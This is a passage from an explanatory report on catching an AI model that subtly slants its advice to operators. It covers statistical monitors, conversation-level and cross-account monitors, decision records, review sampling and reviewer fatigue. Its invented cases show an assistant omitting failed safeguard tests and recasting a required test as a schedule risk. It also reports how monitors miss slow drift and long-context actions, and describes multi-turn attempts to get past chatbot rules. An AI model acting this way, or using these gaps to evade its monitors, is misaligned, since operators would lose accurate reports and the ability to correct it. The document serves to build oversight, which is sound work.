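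A baseline that is 0.05 too low matters less in smaller groups. In a group of 500 messages, it produces a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, which is another reason to group messages by decision. CUSUM's allowance also absorbs some of the error, but false alarms would still come about every 2,700 messages instead of every 10,000. If the baseline were 0.05 too high, CUSUM would take about 155 slanted messages to raise an alarm, up from 114.

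*Average Run Length to False Alarm for Surveillance Schemes* (Gordon and Pollak, 1997) shows how to build change detectors when the general form of the baseline scores is known but one of its parameters is not. These methods assume independent observations, and because they look for a change, they would not reveal a slant that was present from the first message.

Normal scores also change for innocent reasons, such as a model update or a new kind of project. Xie recommends treating an alarm as a possible sign that the whole system has changed. After such a change, the old false-alarm guarantees may no longer hold, and the company may have to rebuild them from new data.

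A company might therefore let its baseline follow recent scores, but the baseline would then follow a slant as well. If the monitor always compared the assistant with its previous month, a steady slant of 0.3 would look normal by the second month. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found this trade-off in simulated groups of AI agents. Monitors with fixed baselines raised alarms when agents were legitimately learning, while monitors with adaptive baselines missed agents that turned bad slowly enough. Helm and his colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

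A company can make the choice less often by finding out why scores have moved before it resets the baseline. For example, it can keep a fixed set of messages that people have checked carefully and have the monitor score them again each month. If their scores rise, the monitor has changed. If their scores stay the same while scores for new messages rise, the assistant or its work has changed, and someone should find out which before the company resets the baseline.

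## Monitors that read whole conversations and compare many of them

A running total of message scores doesn't help if slanted and honest messages get the same scores. Reading the messages together may still reveal the slant, because some of the evidence is in how they relate to each other.

### What reading messages together can reveal

Suppose an assistant tells one team that a test is too noisy to trust, then a week later uses the same test to argue against a safeguard. Each message is reasonable alone, but the two contradict each other. Comparing messages can also reveal an omission, such as when a memo leaves out a result that the assistant reported to someone else two days earlier.

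A one-sided pattern can become clear quickly. In the invented safeguard memos, the system runs eight tests a week, one fails, and it leaves the failed test out of the memo. If it chose which test to omit without regard to the result, it would have a 1 in 8 chance of omitting the failure in any given week, and a 1 in 512 chance of doing so three weeks in a row. A reviewer can spot this by comparing the memos with the logs, without a suspicion score. There could still be an honest explanation, such as a fault that both spoils a test and makes it fail, but by the third week someone should be asking for it.

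Changes in how a question is framed are harder to identify. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, offers a usable criterion. A judge compares the first turn with the last and checks whether the user now understands the matter differently, sees the risk differently or decides by a different logic. The judge disregards a softer tone or a moment's hesitation. Good advice can also change a user's thinking in these ways, so such a change only shows a reviewer where to look.

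A company can write comparisons like these into a monitor's instructions. *TRACE* (2026) reproduces one set meant to protect a chatbot from its users. The chatbot has to consider what the user is trying to achieve across all the turns, whether earlier turns set up a framing that changes the latest request, and whether the user has reworded a request it refused. A monitor meant to protect a team from an AI could similarly check whether the AI has repeated a rejected recommendation under another name.

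The instructions matter because seeing the whole conversation is not enough. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, tested three assistants with harmful goals, either stated in a single request or spread over a conversation. When the goal was spread out, Llama-3.1-8B's harm score rose from 9.85% to 86.36%, and GPT-5-mini's rose from zero to 14.39%. The assistants had every earlier turn in context, but they seem to have answered each request without taking into account where the requests were leading.

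### Rereading the conversation at every turn

A conversation-level monitor judges a whole conversation at once. To catch a problem before the conversation ends, it has to judge the conversation so far at each new turn. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) found that this worked well for picture stories whose hateful meaning emerged only over several images. A monitor that judged the user's requests together, in order, before each new image caught most of the stories and raised very few false alarms.

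Guo and colleagues built a monitor that also reads its own earlier notes. It usually does nothing, but it can ask what a request is for, steer the assistant toward a safer answer, or have it refuse. In training, it scored best when it left harmless users alone and intervened only once or twice with malicious ones.

A monitor that can ask questions would be especially useful with an assistant that advises operators. Dassanayake and colleagues expected deception to be hard to catch partly because a standard monitor cannot question the system it reads. If a monitor could ask "which other settings did you try?", the assistant would have to either disclose what it left out or deny it. A denial would be an explicit false statement that a reviewer could check against the log, so the question would turn part of a diffuse case into something closer to a concentrated act.

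Rereading the whole conversation does not always help, though. In *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a team at the security company Highflame tested monitors on 210 conversations in which users tried over several turns to get round a chatbot's rules, and on 800 harmless ones. The team gave four language models either the whole conversation or just the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse. The F1 score of Llama Guard 4, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The team thinks the harmless turns diluted the evidence.

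Their own detector, DeepContext, keeps a fixed-size memory of the conversation instead of rereading it. A small model converts each new user message into a list of numbers, which a second network uses to update the memory. DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, after 4.24 turns on average, and 86% of its alarms were correct. That works out at about 28 false alarms in the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. It took 19 milliseconds a turn, compared with 125 for Granite Guardian, a larger safety model that caught 57%.

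These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the models it beat were small. A company would also struggle to build a version for diffuse manipulation. DeepContext was trained on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them labelled malicious, and nobody has a comparable collection of examples of assistants slowly misleading their operators. Its memory is 2,048 numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from them which messages to open.

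*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (Vo, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-scam detector trained only on labels for whole calls. It gives a first score after ten seconds and a new one every two seconds. On complete calls with synthetic English speech, it reached an AUROC of 0.995. But nothing in its training rewarded early detection, and a high score for one stretch of a call does not reliably show where the fraud is. A company may know that a past conversation was slanted without knowing when the slant began. It should not assume that a monitor trained on such labels will warn anyone in time.

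### The cost of rereading

A conversation of 100 messages with 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) contains 50,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the conversation from the start at every new message reads about 2.5 million tokens in total, 50 times as many. It can avoid much of this work by storing the results of its earlier reading, but long conversations still take a lot of computation. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), computing three warning signals for one new turn took 73 milliseconds in a conversation of 8 turns and 1,743 milliseconds in one of 128.

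Monitors that reason before they answer take more time and computation. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), one ran before every action an agent took. Each call took about 33 seconds, and even with stored results the monitor used 4 to 8 times as much computation as some agents and 41 to 64 times as much as others.

This is less of an obstacle for messages to operators, because the monitor can skip the thousands of actions that nobody reads about, and a memo can usually wait half a minute. At 33 seconds each, the 10,000 messages in the invented month would occupy one processor for about 92 hours. Processing them in batches of 24, which *The Agent Knew* also tested, would cut that to about nine hours. Either would be a negligible amount of computing for a company that trains its own models.

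Accuracy is the bigger worry in long transcripts. Martin and Roger (2026), in *Classifier Context Rot*, asked Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find a coding agent's dangerous action, such as disabling a firewall. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times more often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless work. They did worst when the action was in the middle of the transcript. One monitor that didn't reason first caught only 5% of the actions when 500,000 harmless tokens came before them and 100,000 came after. Checking more often helped, because the action was then recent when the monitor checked. Reminders inserted throughout the transcript helped with obvious actions but not with subtler ones in the middle.

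All of these acts were short. Martin and Roger did not test behavior spread over a whole transcript, which they suspect would be even harder for monitors to detect.

Newer models are very good at the related task of finding planted messages in a full transcript. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read 2,520 harmful conversations and named the exact group of planted messages in 2,516 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 was right every time it answered, but it refused to answer in 741 cases, and a company needs a plan for conversations that its monitor won't assess. Both models were much worse at predicting whether the agent would act (0.68, compared with 0.98 for the best method in the study), so a monitor may find the right messages but misjudge how much they influenced anyone. An assistant's slanted advice may also be harder to find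 than planted messages, which may stand out from the surrounding text, because the assistant writes all of its advice in the same voice.

### Summaries of summaries

The 500 messages about the safeguard might come to 200,000 tokens, and the work behind them to many millions. A monitor can work from summaries instead of reading all of that at once. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this after it gave Claude the ability to operate a computer. A score for a single request to click a button cannot distinguish a software test from a scheme to fake clicks on advertisements.

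The method has three stages:

1. A model summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The original can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It rates the possible harm and cites representative interactions.
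3. A person reads the worrying reports. If a report seems right, the person then reads the interactions it cites and a random sample of the others.

The random sample is a valuable precaution because the citations show only what the summarizing model selected as important. The model may also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, as it did with some attempts to buy materials for explosives.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. The reports on overall patterns are harder to check because they rest on more inference. Sumers and colleagues say these reports proved highly reliable in practice, but give no percentage.

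Those figures may not apply to slanted advice, which can depend on a single word. In the invented planning case, a summary of week three might read "drafted the project plan and listed the main schedule risks". That is accurate, and most people would call it complete, but it leaves out that a condition for going ahead had turned into a risk.

Random omissions from the summaries would do little damage, since a slant that runs through 500 messages would still be visible if ten were lost. A summarizer is more dangerous if it drops the same sort of detail every time, such as hedges, exact wording or the order in which the assistant raised things. A company can reduce this risk by requiring each summary to quote the assistant's recommendations and state how the assistant described each open requirement. The summarizer should also see the logs, because if a memo omits a failed test, a summary based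 only on that memo will omit it too.

### Comparing sessions and accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dealt with a prohibited task that someone splits across several user accounts, so that each account appears to be doing ordinary work. Their monitor handles each new request as follows:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation around it, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
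2. Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.
3. The system compares the embedding with the center of each existing cluster, or group of related texts from any account. It adds the text to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. The system adds up the highest scores in the cluster. It also checks that enough earlier texts in the cluster were suspicious.
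5. If the cluster passes both checks, or the request alone scores fairly high, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious texts from the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 split tasks in simulated traffic built from existing records of coding agents and web assistants, with 10 or 100 honest conversations for each harmful one. They counted a task as caught if the monitor refused any harmful part of it.

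| Honest conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Honest conversations refused | Split tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Cross-account | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Cross-account | 4.30% | 85.0% |

The cross-account monitor also caught tasks about 30% earlier. With 100 honest conversations per harmful one, the measure of time to detection fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as honest traffic grows, though the table doesn't show this directly because the false-alarm rates at the two levels of traffic differ. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, 1.47%, is a burden at scale, since it means about 400 false refusals among 27,200 honest conversations, in traffic with only 272 harmful ones.

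About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the system compares a new request with the cluster centers rather than with every earlier conversation and rarely calls the model that reads across accounts. The data it must store grows in proportion to the number of clusters.

Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it and found two weaknesses. Related texts that used different vocabulary could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous texts also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version therefore checks several related clusters, removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious texts. Text aimed at a monitor can also influence its judgment, and this monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions that contained such text.

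### What carries over to operators

Much of the difficulty in that experiment came from not knowing which accounts belonged together. A company that monitors its own assistant knows who sent every message, so it doesn't need clustering to link all the conversations in which copies of the same model advised different teams.

But the split tasks had a forbidden end product, which the reading model could recognize once it saw the pieces together. In the planning case, the pieces add up to a team going ahead without finishing a test, which companies sometimes do for good reasons. The reading model therefore has to answer different questions, such as whether the evidence supports the recommendation and what the assistant knew but didn't pass on.

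Two of the design's settings would also have to change. Adding up only the highest scores discards most of the evidence when every message is slightly slanted. For the 500 messages about the safeguard, the sum of the ten highest scores would be only about 1.9 standard deviations above what honest messages would produce, compared with 6.7 for the sum of all 500.

The other setting is in the reading model's instructions, which give repetition within one session less weight than the same pattern across several. That makes sense for users who open many accounts, but an operator may work with an assistant in a single thread for weeks. This weighting may also partly explain why the monitor flagged more requests when related activity built up across sessions, but not when a single conversation grew beyond about 8,000 tokens.

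### A record for each decision

Clusters group texts by topic, while the operators' problem is a decision. A company could therefore open a record when a decision first comes up and have a separate model add an entry whenever the assistant says something that bears on it. For the team in the invented planning case, the record might look like this:

| When | What the assistant advised | Evidence it cited | What it left out | How it treated the test |
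|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Nothing | Two of ten parts unfinished, four days to go | Nothing found | Condition |
| Week 2 | Nothing directly | The unfinished parts overlap with the finished ones | What only the unfinished parts cover | Condition, partly redundant |
| Week 3 | A plan with the test under "schedule risks" | A late delivery and a holiday | That going ahead depends on the test | Schedule risk |
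| Week 4 | Discussing the cost of waiting | None | The cost of going ahead without the test | Source of delay |
| Meeting | Weighing costs against benefits | A table of both | That the team never agreed to drop the condition | Trade-off |

No single entry is damning, and the record doesn't prove that the assistant meant any harm, but the last column gives the team enough to act on. The team can make it a rule that only a named person may change a condition. The week-three entry would then trigger a short question to the team lead about whether the test, which the plan now lists as a risk, is still a condition. The lead can answer in a minute. The question is appropriate whether the assistant was manipulating the team, chose the heading carelessly, or had picked up the phrase from someone on the team.

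The record also shows that the remaining parts could have finished long ago, which is easy to miss in the messages. They needed four days in week one, and three weeks later the team is still discussing whether to accept the delay. Perhaps nobody started them. Someone who sees the first and fourth entries together will probably ask about this at once, and the answer may settle the matter without any debate about whether the delay is worthwhile.

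The column for omissions is the hardest to fill in. The model that keeps the record needs the test plan, the logs and the assistant's messages to other people. Even with these, it can't list experiments that nobody ran, so an entry of "nothing found" doesn't show that nothing was omitted. The assistant must not keep the record, for the same reason that it should not write its own log. Quoting the assistant's exact words in each entry would let a reviewer check whether the record is fair.

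Records would also let a company compare the assistant's advice across decisions. If the assistant had advised on 12 safeguards and argued for weakening 11 of them, the company would want to know why. Those 11 safeguards might all have been poor. To check, the company could give the same evidence to a different model and see whether it makes the same recommendations, though models from the same developer might share a bias.

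The main weakness of these records is that they miss any decision for which nobody opened one. An engineer who asks what caused a bug doesn't think of the answer as a decision, so may not open a record. Clustering could help by finding subjects that the assistant keeps returning to and that have no record yet. No one has published a test of such records against diffuse manipulation, so we don't know how well they would work.

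### Storage, sampling and staff privacy

A monitor can compare messages only if the company has kept them. Storing them takes little space, since 10,000 messages of 500 words come to about 30 megabytes. Deciding how long to keep them and who may read them is harder.

AI companies and their customers have recently disagreed about this. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it previously did not keep. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Thirty days would barely cover the invented planning case and would not cover the six weeks of safeguard memos. For advice to operators, it would make more sense to keep the messages until some time after the decision the advice concerns.

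The same policy includes protections a company could copy for its own staff. Nobody can read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one in specific circumstances, such as when an automatic system has flagged it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Unflagged data is normally deleted automatically.

Staff have reason to want such protections, because they tell an assistant about half-formed doubts, mistakes and disagreements with their managers. A record for each decision would be more revealing than the raw messages, because it could show who hesitated and who gave way. A company should keep these records out of performance reviews, and the entries can name the decision without naming the person who asked.

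Another approach is to monitor messages automatically while limiting who can read them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the data under its own encryption keys, automatic systems scan a moving window of it, and any alerts go to the customer's staff. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing a system that sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, not the text. A company could do something similar internally by sending alerts to the team concerned before anyone else. Somebody must still be able to open the messages, because a signal alone can't show what a memo left out.

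Monitoring only a sample of messages reduces cost and intrusion, but it can leave too few messages to compare. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that one of the company's monitors read 25% of the more consequential tool calls by common coding agents and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models used tools. At 25%, a monitor would see about 125 of the 500 slanted messages, which would still stand out by 3.4 standard deviations. At 0.2%, it would see about one, with nothing to compare it to. A company that can't afford to read everything would do better to choose a few decisions and read every message about them than to sample messages across all decisions.

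Some conversations will be missing from the logs. The same commentary describes an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, giving an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If an agent had instead given the employee slanted advice, there would have been no missing jobs to alert staff.

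## Spending review hours on decisions and rates

Running totals and decision records can show reviewers where to look, but the review still takes people's time. In the invented month, the reviewers had 20 hours, enough to read 100 of the assistant's 10,000 messages at 12 minutes each, including a look at the logs. Spending those hours on the 100 highest-scoring messages works well against one blatant message, but there are better ways to use them against 500 messages that each lean slightly against a safeguard.

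### Four ways to spend 20 hours

The reviewers could instead read 100 randomly chosen messages, or everything the assistant wrote about one decision. The 500 messages about the safeguard come to roughly 150,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes about ten of the 20 hours and leaves ten for checking the logs. The reviewers could also redo the work behind the decision without reading the messages. If each test of the safeguard takes 50 minutes of staff time, 20 hours is enough for 24 tests.

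| Use of the 20 hours | Slanted messages read | Chance of finding one blatant false report | What it reveals about the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest scores | About 10 | 95% | Very little |
| 100 random messages | About 5 | 1% | A rough rate, if reviewers can recognize slant |
| All messages on one decision | 500, if it is the right decision | High if the report concerns that decision, otherwise none | How the advice changed and what it left out |
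| 24 repeated tests | None | Only if the tests contradict it | Whether the advice was right |

The last two options depend on choosing the right decision. If the month's messages covered 20 decisions equally, a random choice would find the slanted one 5% of the time. A company should therefore start with decisions that weaken a protection and are hard to reverse, and add any that a running total has flagged. Picking a few at random also makes sense, since nobody can be sure which decisions matter. But if one decision in 20 were slanted every month and the company examined one a month at random, it would have only a 46% chance of examining a slanted one within a year.

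### What a random sample can show

If 100 random messages are all clean, the company can be 95% confident that less than about 3% of all its messages are bad. When a share p of messages is bad, the chance of drawing 100 good ones is (1 − p)^100, which falls to 5% when p is 2.95%. So a clean sample is compatible with almost 300 bad messages among the month's 10,000. To be 95% confident that there are fewer than ten, reviewers would have to read about 2,600 messages and find no bad ones.

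This assumes that reviewers recognize a bad message when they read one. They can for some faults, such as a failed test that appears in the log but not in the memo. If 5% of messages had a fault like that, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain at least one. Finding exactly five would put the true rate between 1.6% and 11.3%, a wide range but enough to start an investigation.

Slight slant is another matter. Suppose reviewers mark 30% of slanted messages as suspicious, but also 20% of honest ones. If the assistant is honest, they will mark 20% of a random sample. If 5% of its messages are slanted, they will mark

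0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 20% = 20.5%.

Detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 55,000 reviews, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the slant. At 100 reviews a month, that would take about 46 years. This assumes the company knows the 20% figure exactly. If it had to measure that figure on messages it knew to be honest, it would need about 110,000 reviews of those messages and another 110,000 of the messages it is testing.

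Sampling only the messages about one decision takes far fewer reviews. If all the messages about the safeguard are slanted, reviewers will mark 30% of them instead of 20%, and about 155 reviews are enough to tell the difference. The number of reviews needed grows roughly with the square of the dilution, so mixing the slanted messages with 19 times as many honest ones multiplies that number by more than 350. If only half of the messages about the safeguard were slanted, reviewers would need to check about 590 of them, which is more than exist.

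A random sample of all traffic is useful for finding common faults that reviewers can check against a reference. It is close to useless for finding rare or faint slant, so a company shouldn't cite a clean sample as evidence that there is no such slant.

### Redoing the work

In the invented safeguard memos, the assistant reported 42 tests with no failures, but the safeguard actually failed one test in eight. Someone who ran 24 new tests would expect about three failures and have a 96% chance of seeing at least one. Three failures would be hard to explain by chance, because if the memos were complete and the failure rate were the same in both sets, all three would fall in the new set only about 4% of the time.

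Counting the runs in the log would be even quicker, if the log is complete. But the new tests measure what the team cares about, which is how often the safeguard fails. They show that it fails too often, and this is true whether the assistant was manipulating the team, made a mistake or worked from a faulty log, so nobody has to settle the assistant's motives first.

Redoing the work also often takes less time than reviewing the messages. The 155 reviews within one decision would take 31 hours, compared with 20 for the new tests, and would show only that the messages were slanted. The 55,000 reviews would take 11,000 hours, more than five years of one person's work.

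The person who redoes the work should get the question and the raw materials, but not the assistant's report. Someone who starts from the assistant's code, dataset and two failed settings will probably repeat its choices and reach the same conclusion. When a full repeat would take weeks of computing, it may be enough to repeat a smaller version or only the step the conclusion most depends on. A different AI system can do much of this work.

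Reviewers cannot check some decisions by redoing work. In the planning case, where a required test gradually became a "schedule risk", every fact the assistant gave was true and no experiment was in doubt. Reviewers would instead have to read the messages in order, or the record of the decision if someone kept one.

### Small errors in financial audits

Financial auditors have long had to deal with errors that are harmless individually but serious when added up. They begin by setting materiality, roughly the size of error that could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. If materiality is £1 million, 40 errors of £30,000 would together exceed it, although each is far below it.

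Auditors therefore also set a lower figure called performance materiality. The international standard, IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), defines it as an amount low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors together are unlikely to exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance* explains that an audit planned to find only individually material errors overlooks the combined effect of smaller ones and "leaves no margin for possible undetected misstatements".

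Under the UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC) standard, an error below the threshold can still be material because of its circumstances. Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, requires auditors to judge uncorrected errors both individually and together. If managers refuse to correct an error, the auditor must find out why and take the reasons into account.

A company could apply this to the safeguard memos. Suppose it accepts a safeguard that fails at most 5% of tests. Two omitted failures would make the record two in 44, or 4.5%, which still passes, but three would make it three in 45, or 6.7%, which doesn't. The company should not wait for a reviewer to find three. A reviewer who checks one of the six memos and finds one omitted failure should assume the others may have the same fault, which would mean six failures in 48 tests. The Australian rule about refusals also applies, so an assistant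 that keeps leaving out failures after someone has corrected it deserves more suspicion than one that stops.

The comparison with auditing accounts is limited in three ways. Auditors can add up accounting errors because they are all measured in pounds, but a missing caveat and a cost mentioned before a benefit have no common unit. Auditors can also check an entry against an invoice or a bank statement, while no such record shows the right advice on whether a test is worth four days. Finally, correcting an old memo may not undo what its readers came to believe, even though the same kind of correction would repair a set of accounts.

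### Reviewers who rarely find anything

All these plans rely on people who may read for weeks without finding a real case, and people do this kind of work badly. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures designed to resemble baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

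Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, when about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The settings differed in other ways, but lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the higher miss rate, because the radiologists did worse when they believed real patients were involved.

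People may be most likely to miss the rarest targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from non-targets about as well, but they became much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true figure is probably lower. The shift was greater when people learned after each answer whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there was nothing there.

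Another experiment found the opposite. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short proposals for scientific studies. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% as they went. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. In a simpler version, people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and called more purple dots blue as blue ones became rare. Neither warning them about the change nor paying them to be consistent prevented this.

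Feedback seems to explain much of the conflict. Levari and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their judgments were right. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, had 803 people judge photographs of moles and skin cancers online, with and without feedback. With feedback, they missed more cancers when cancers were rarer. Without feedback, that effect disappeared, and a slight shift in the direction Levari found was not statistically significant. Caruso and colleagues cite other work that reproduced Levari's result without feedback, so that result is probably real but doesn't always appear.

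A company's reviewers could gradually become too lenient or too strict. Those who check test reports against a log find out each time whether the report was accurate. It nearly always is, so they may stop expecting false ones. Those who judge slant seldom learn whether they were right, and might start to see it in ordinary criticism. Most of these experiments involved looking at pictures for a few seconds, so they may not predict how people read memos. But even a small shift would matter when estimating rates from a sample. If reviewers went from marking 20% of honest messages to marking 21%, the change would be twice as large as the effect of 500 slanted messages.

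One remedy is to mix known cases into the reviewers' work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), volunteers searching for a letter T among Ls found more of the rare Ts when the experimenters added 50 extra trials that each contained one. The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the added ones. A company lacks real slanted messages to imitate, so its test cases may train reviewers to find the wrong thing.

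*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding cases did not improve detection over the simpler measure of having two people read each scan. The evidence on pairs is also mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including having two people search together. Of these, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

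Changing the question might help more. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like the target instead of saying whether a target was there. The rarity effect vanished, but it came back in a later experiment that followed the choice with a yes-or-no question. Reviewers could pick the most one-sided message in each batch and compare it with the working files. "Did the memo leave out any runs?" is a better question than "Is this suspicious?" because the answer doesn't depend on the messages they read earlier.

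### Responding to an alarm that proves nothing

The review will often end with a suspicion that nobody can confirm. The messages about a decision lean one way and a few omissions look convenient, but each has an innocent explanation. The company then has to choose a response without knowing whether the assistant did anything wrong.

The choice depends on how much time the response takes as well as how strong the suspicion is. Suppose one such alarm in ten is right, following slanted advice would set the team back 60 working days, and a check would catch half of the slanted cases. On average the check saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 60 = 3 days, so a second opinion that takes half a day is worthwhile but a four-day pause is not. If the decision were hard to reverse and a mistake would set the team back 200 days, the average saving would be ten days and the pause would be justified too.

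Asking a different model for a second opinion usually takes the least effort, but it won't settle much on its own. If the second model disagreed with 20% of honest recommendations and 50% of slanted ones, a disagreement would raise a 10% suspicion that a recommendation was slanted to about 22%, and agreement would lower it to about 6%. The reasons for a disagreement are more useful than the verdict, because the team can use them to decide what to check. The second model should also gather its own evidence, because if it sees only what the assistant collected, it will miss whatever the assistant left out.

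A team can counter one-sidedness by having someone write an argument for the opposite view. In the planning case, this would be the best argument for keeping the test as a condition, and the team would read it alongside the assistant's table of costs. If the assistant was right, the opposing argument could mislead the team, because a capable model can argue persuasively for almost anything. The writer should therefore stick to facts the team can check and say which of them would change the decision.

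A fresh reviewer helps because the team has been reading the assistant's messages for weeks. This person should see the question and the evidence first, write down a recommendation, and only then read the assistant's. This takes longer than asking a colleague for a quick look, but a colleague who starts with the assistant's summary isn't a fresh reviewer.

Delaying a decision does little unless the time is used to find something out. If persuasion fades at the rate estimated earlier from the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, about 81% of it remains after a week. The planning team could use a four-day pause to finish the test, which would settle the argument. The existing protection should stay in place during the pause, because otherwise a system trying to weaken it could benefit from the delay.

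Organizations face a similar problem with employees who might be leaking or sabotaging. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply the methods of personnel security to AI systems. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by acting in potentially harmful ways, and think the definition fits an AI as well as a person. Most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined, so vetting at the start isn't enough. Organizations are supposed to keep monitoring people and looking after them once they have access, act on early warning signs, and give colleagues a confidential way to report unusual behavior.

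Staff could use a channel like that to report that an assistant keeps returning to the same point, without having to accuse it of manipulation. Martin and Mercer also suggest having models from different vendors check each other's outputs, much as colleagues notice one another's behavior. But they don't give a procedure for handling a suspicion too weak to act on openly, and they call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both people and AI. A company can test an assistant in a way it can't test an employee, by giving a copy the same task 20 times, with small changes, and seeing whether the advice always leans the same way.

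### Showing people the tactics

A company can show the suspicion to the person reading the advice instead of acting on it without telling them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that does this. The 488 participants, all in the US, asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they had chosen. The researchers had told the chatbot to push them toward a harmful goal without revealing it. For example, it would steer someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk choices.

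About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply showed the kind of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Participants could click on the reply to see the phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary showed what share of the conversation had used such tactics.

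Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal, and those with the disclosures moved 3.3, or 78% less. The disclosures worked much better than the general warnings about bias in the autocomplete experiments. They were also far more specific, though the study can't show which part of the interface reduced the shift.

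Even among participants who saw the disclosures, 40.5% of messages to the chatbot showed no resistance. In most of the other messages, participants argued with the advice or tried to redirect the chatbot, and fewer than 5% of all messages questioned its motives. Confidence in the final rating rose by about 11 points in both groups. A manager therefore couldn't tell from the conversation whether an operator who sounds sure and keeps cooperating has been influenced a lot or hardly at all.

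This would be hard to use at work mainly because it relied on labels that were almost perfect by design. The chatbot planned its tactic before writing each reply, and the interface took its labels from that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, it barely agreed with human raters. Its kappa was between 0.010 and 0.106, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa between the two human raters was only 0.352 to 0.486. A company's monitor would have to work from the text, possibly with the help of logs, and would be looking for a slant subtler than flattery or false scarcity.

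The layout is easier to copy. In early interviews, people rarely used a detailed panel beside the chat and found it overwhelming, but they read short tags under the messages. An operator is more likely to notice the line "this was a condition in week one" under a project plan than to open a dashboard.

### The cost of doubting good advice

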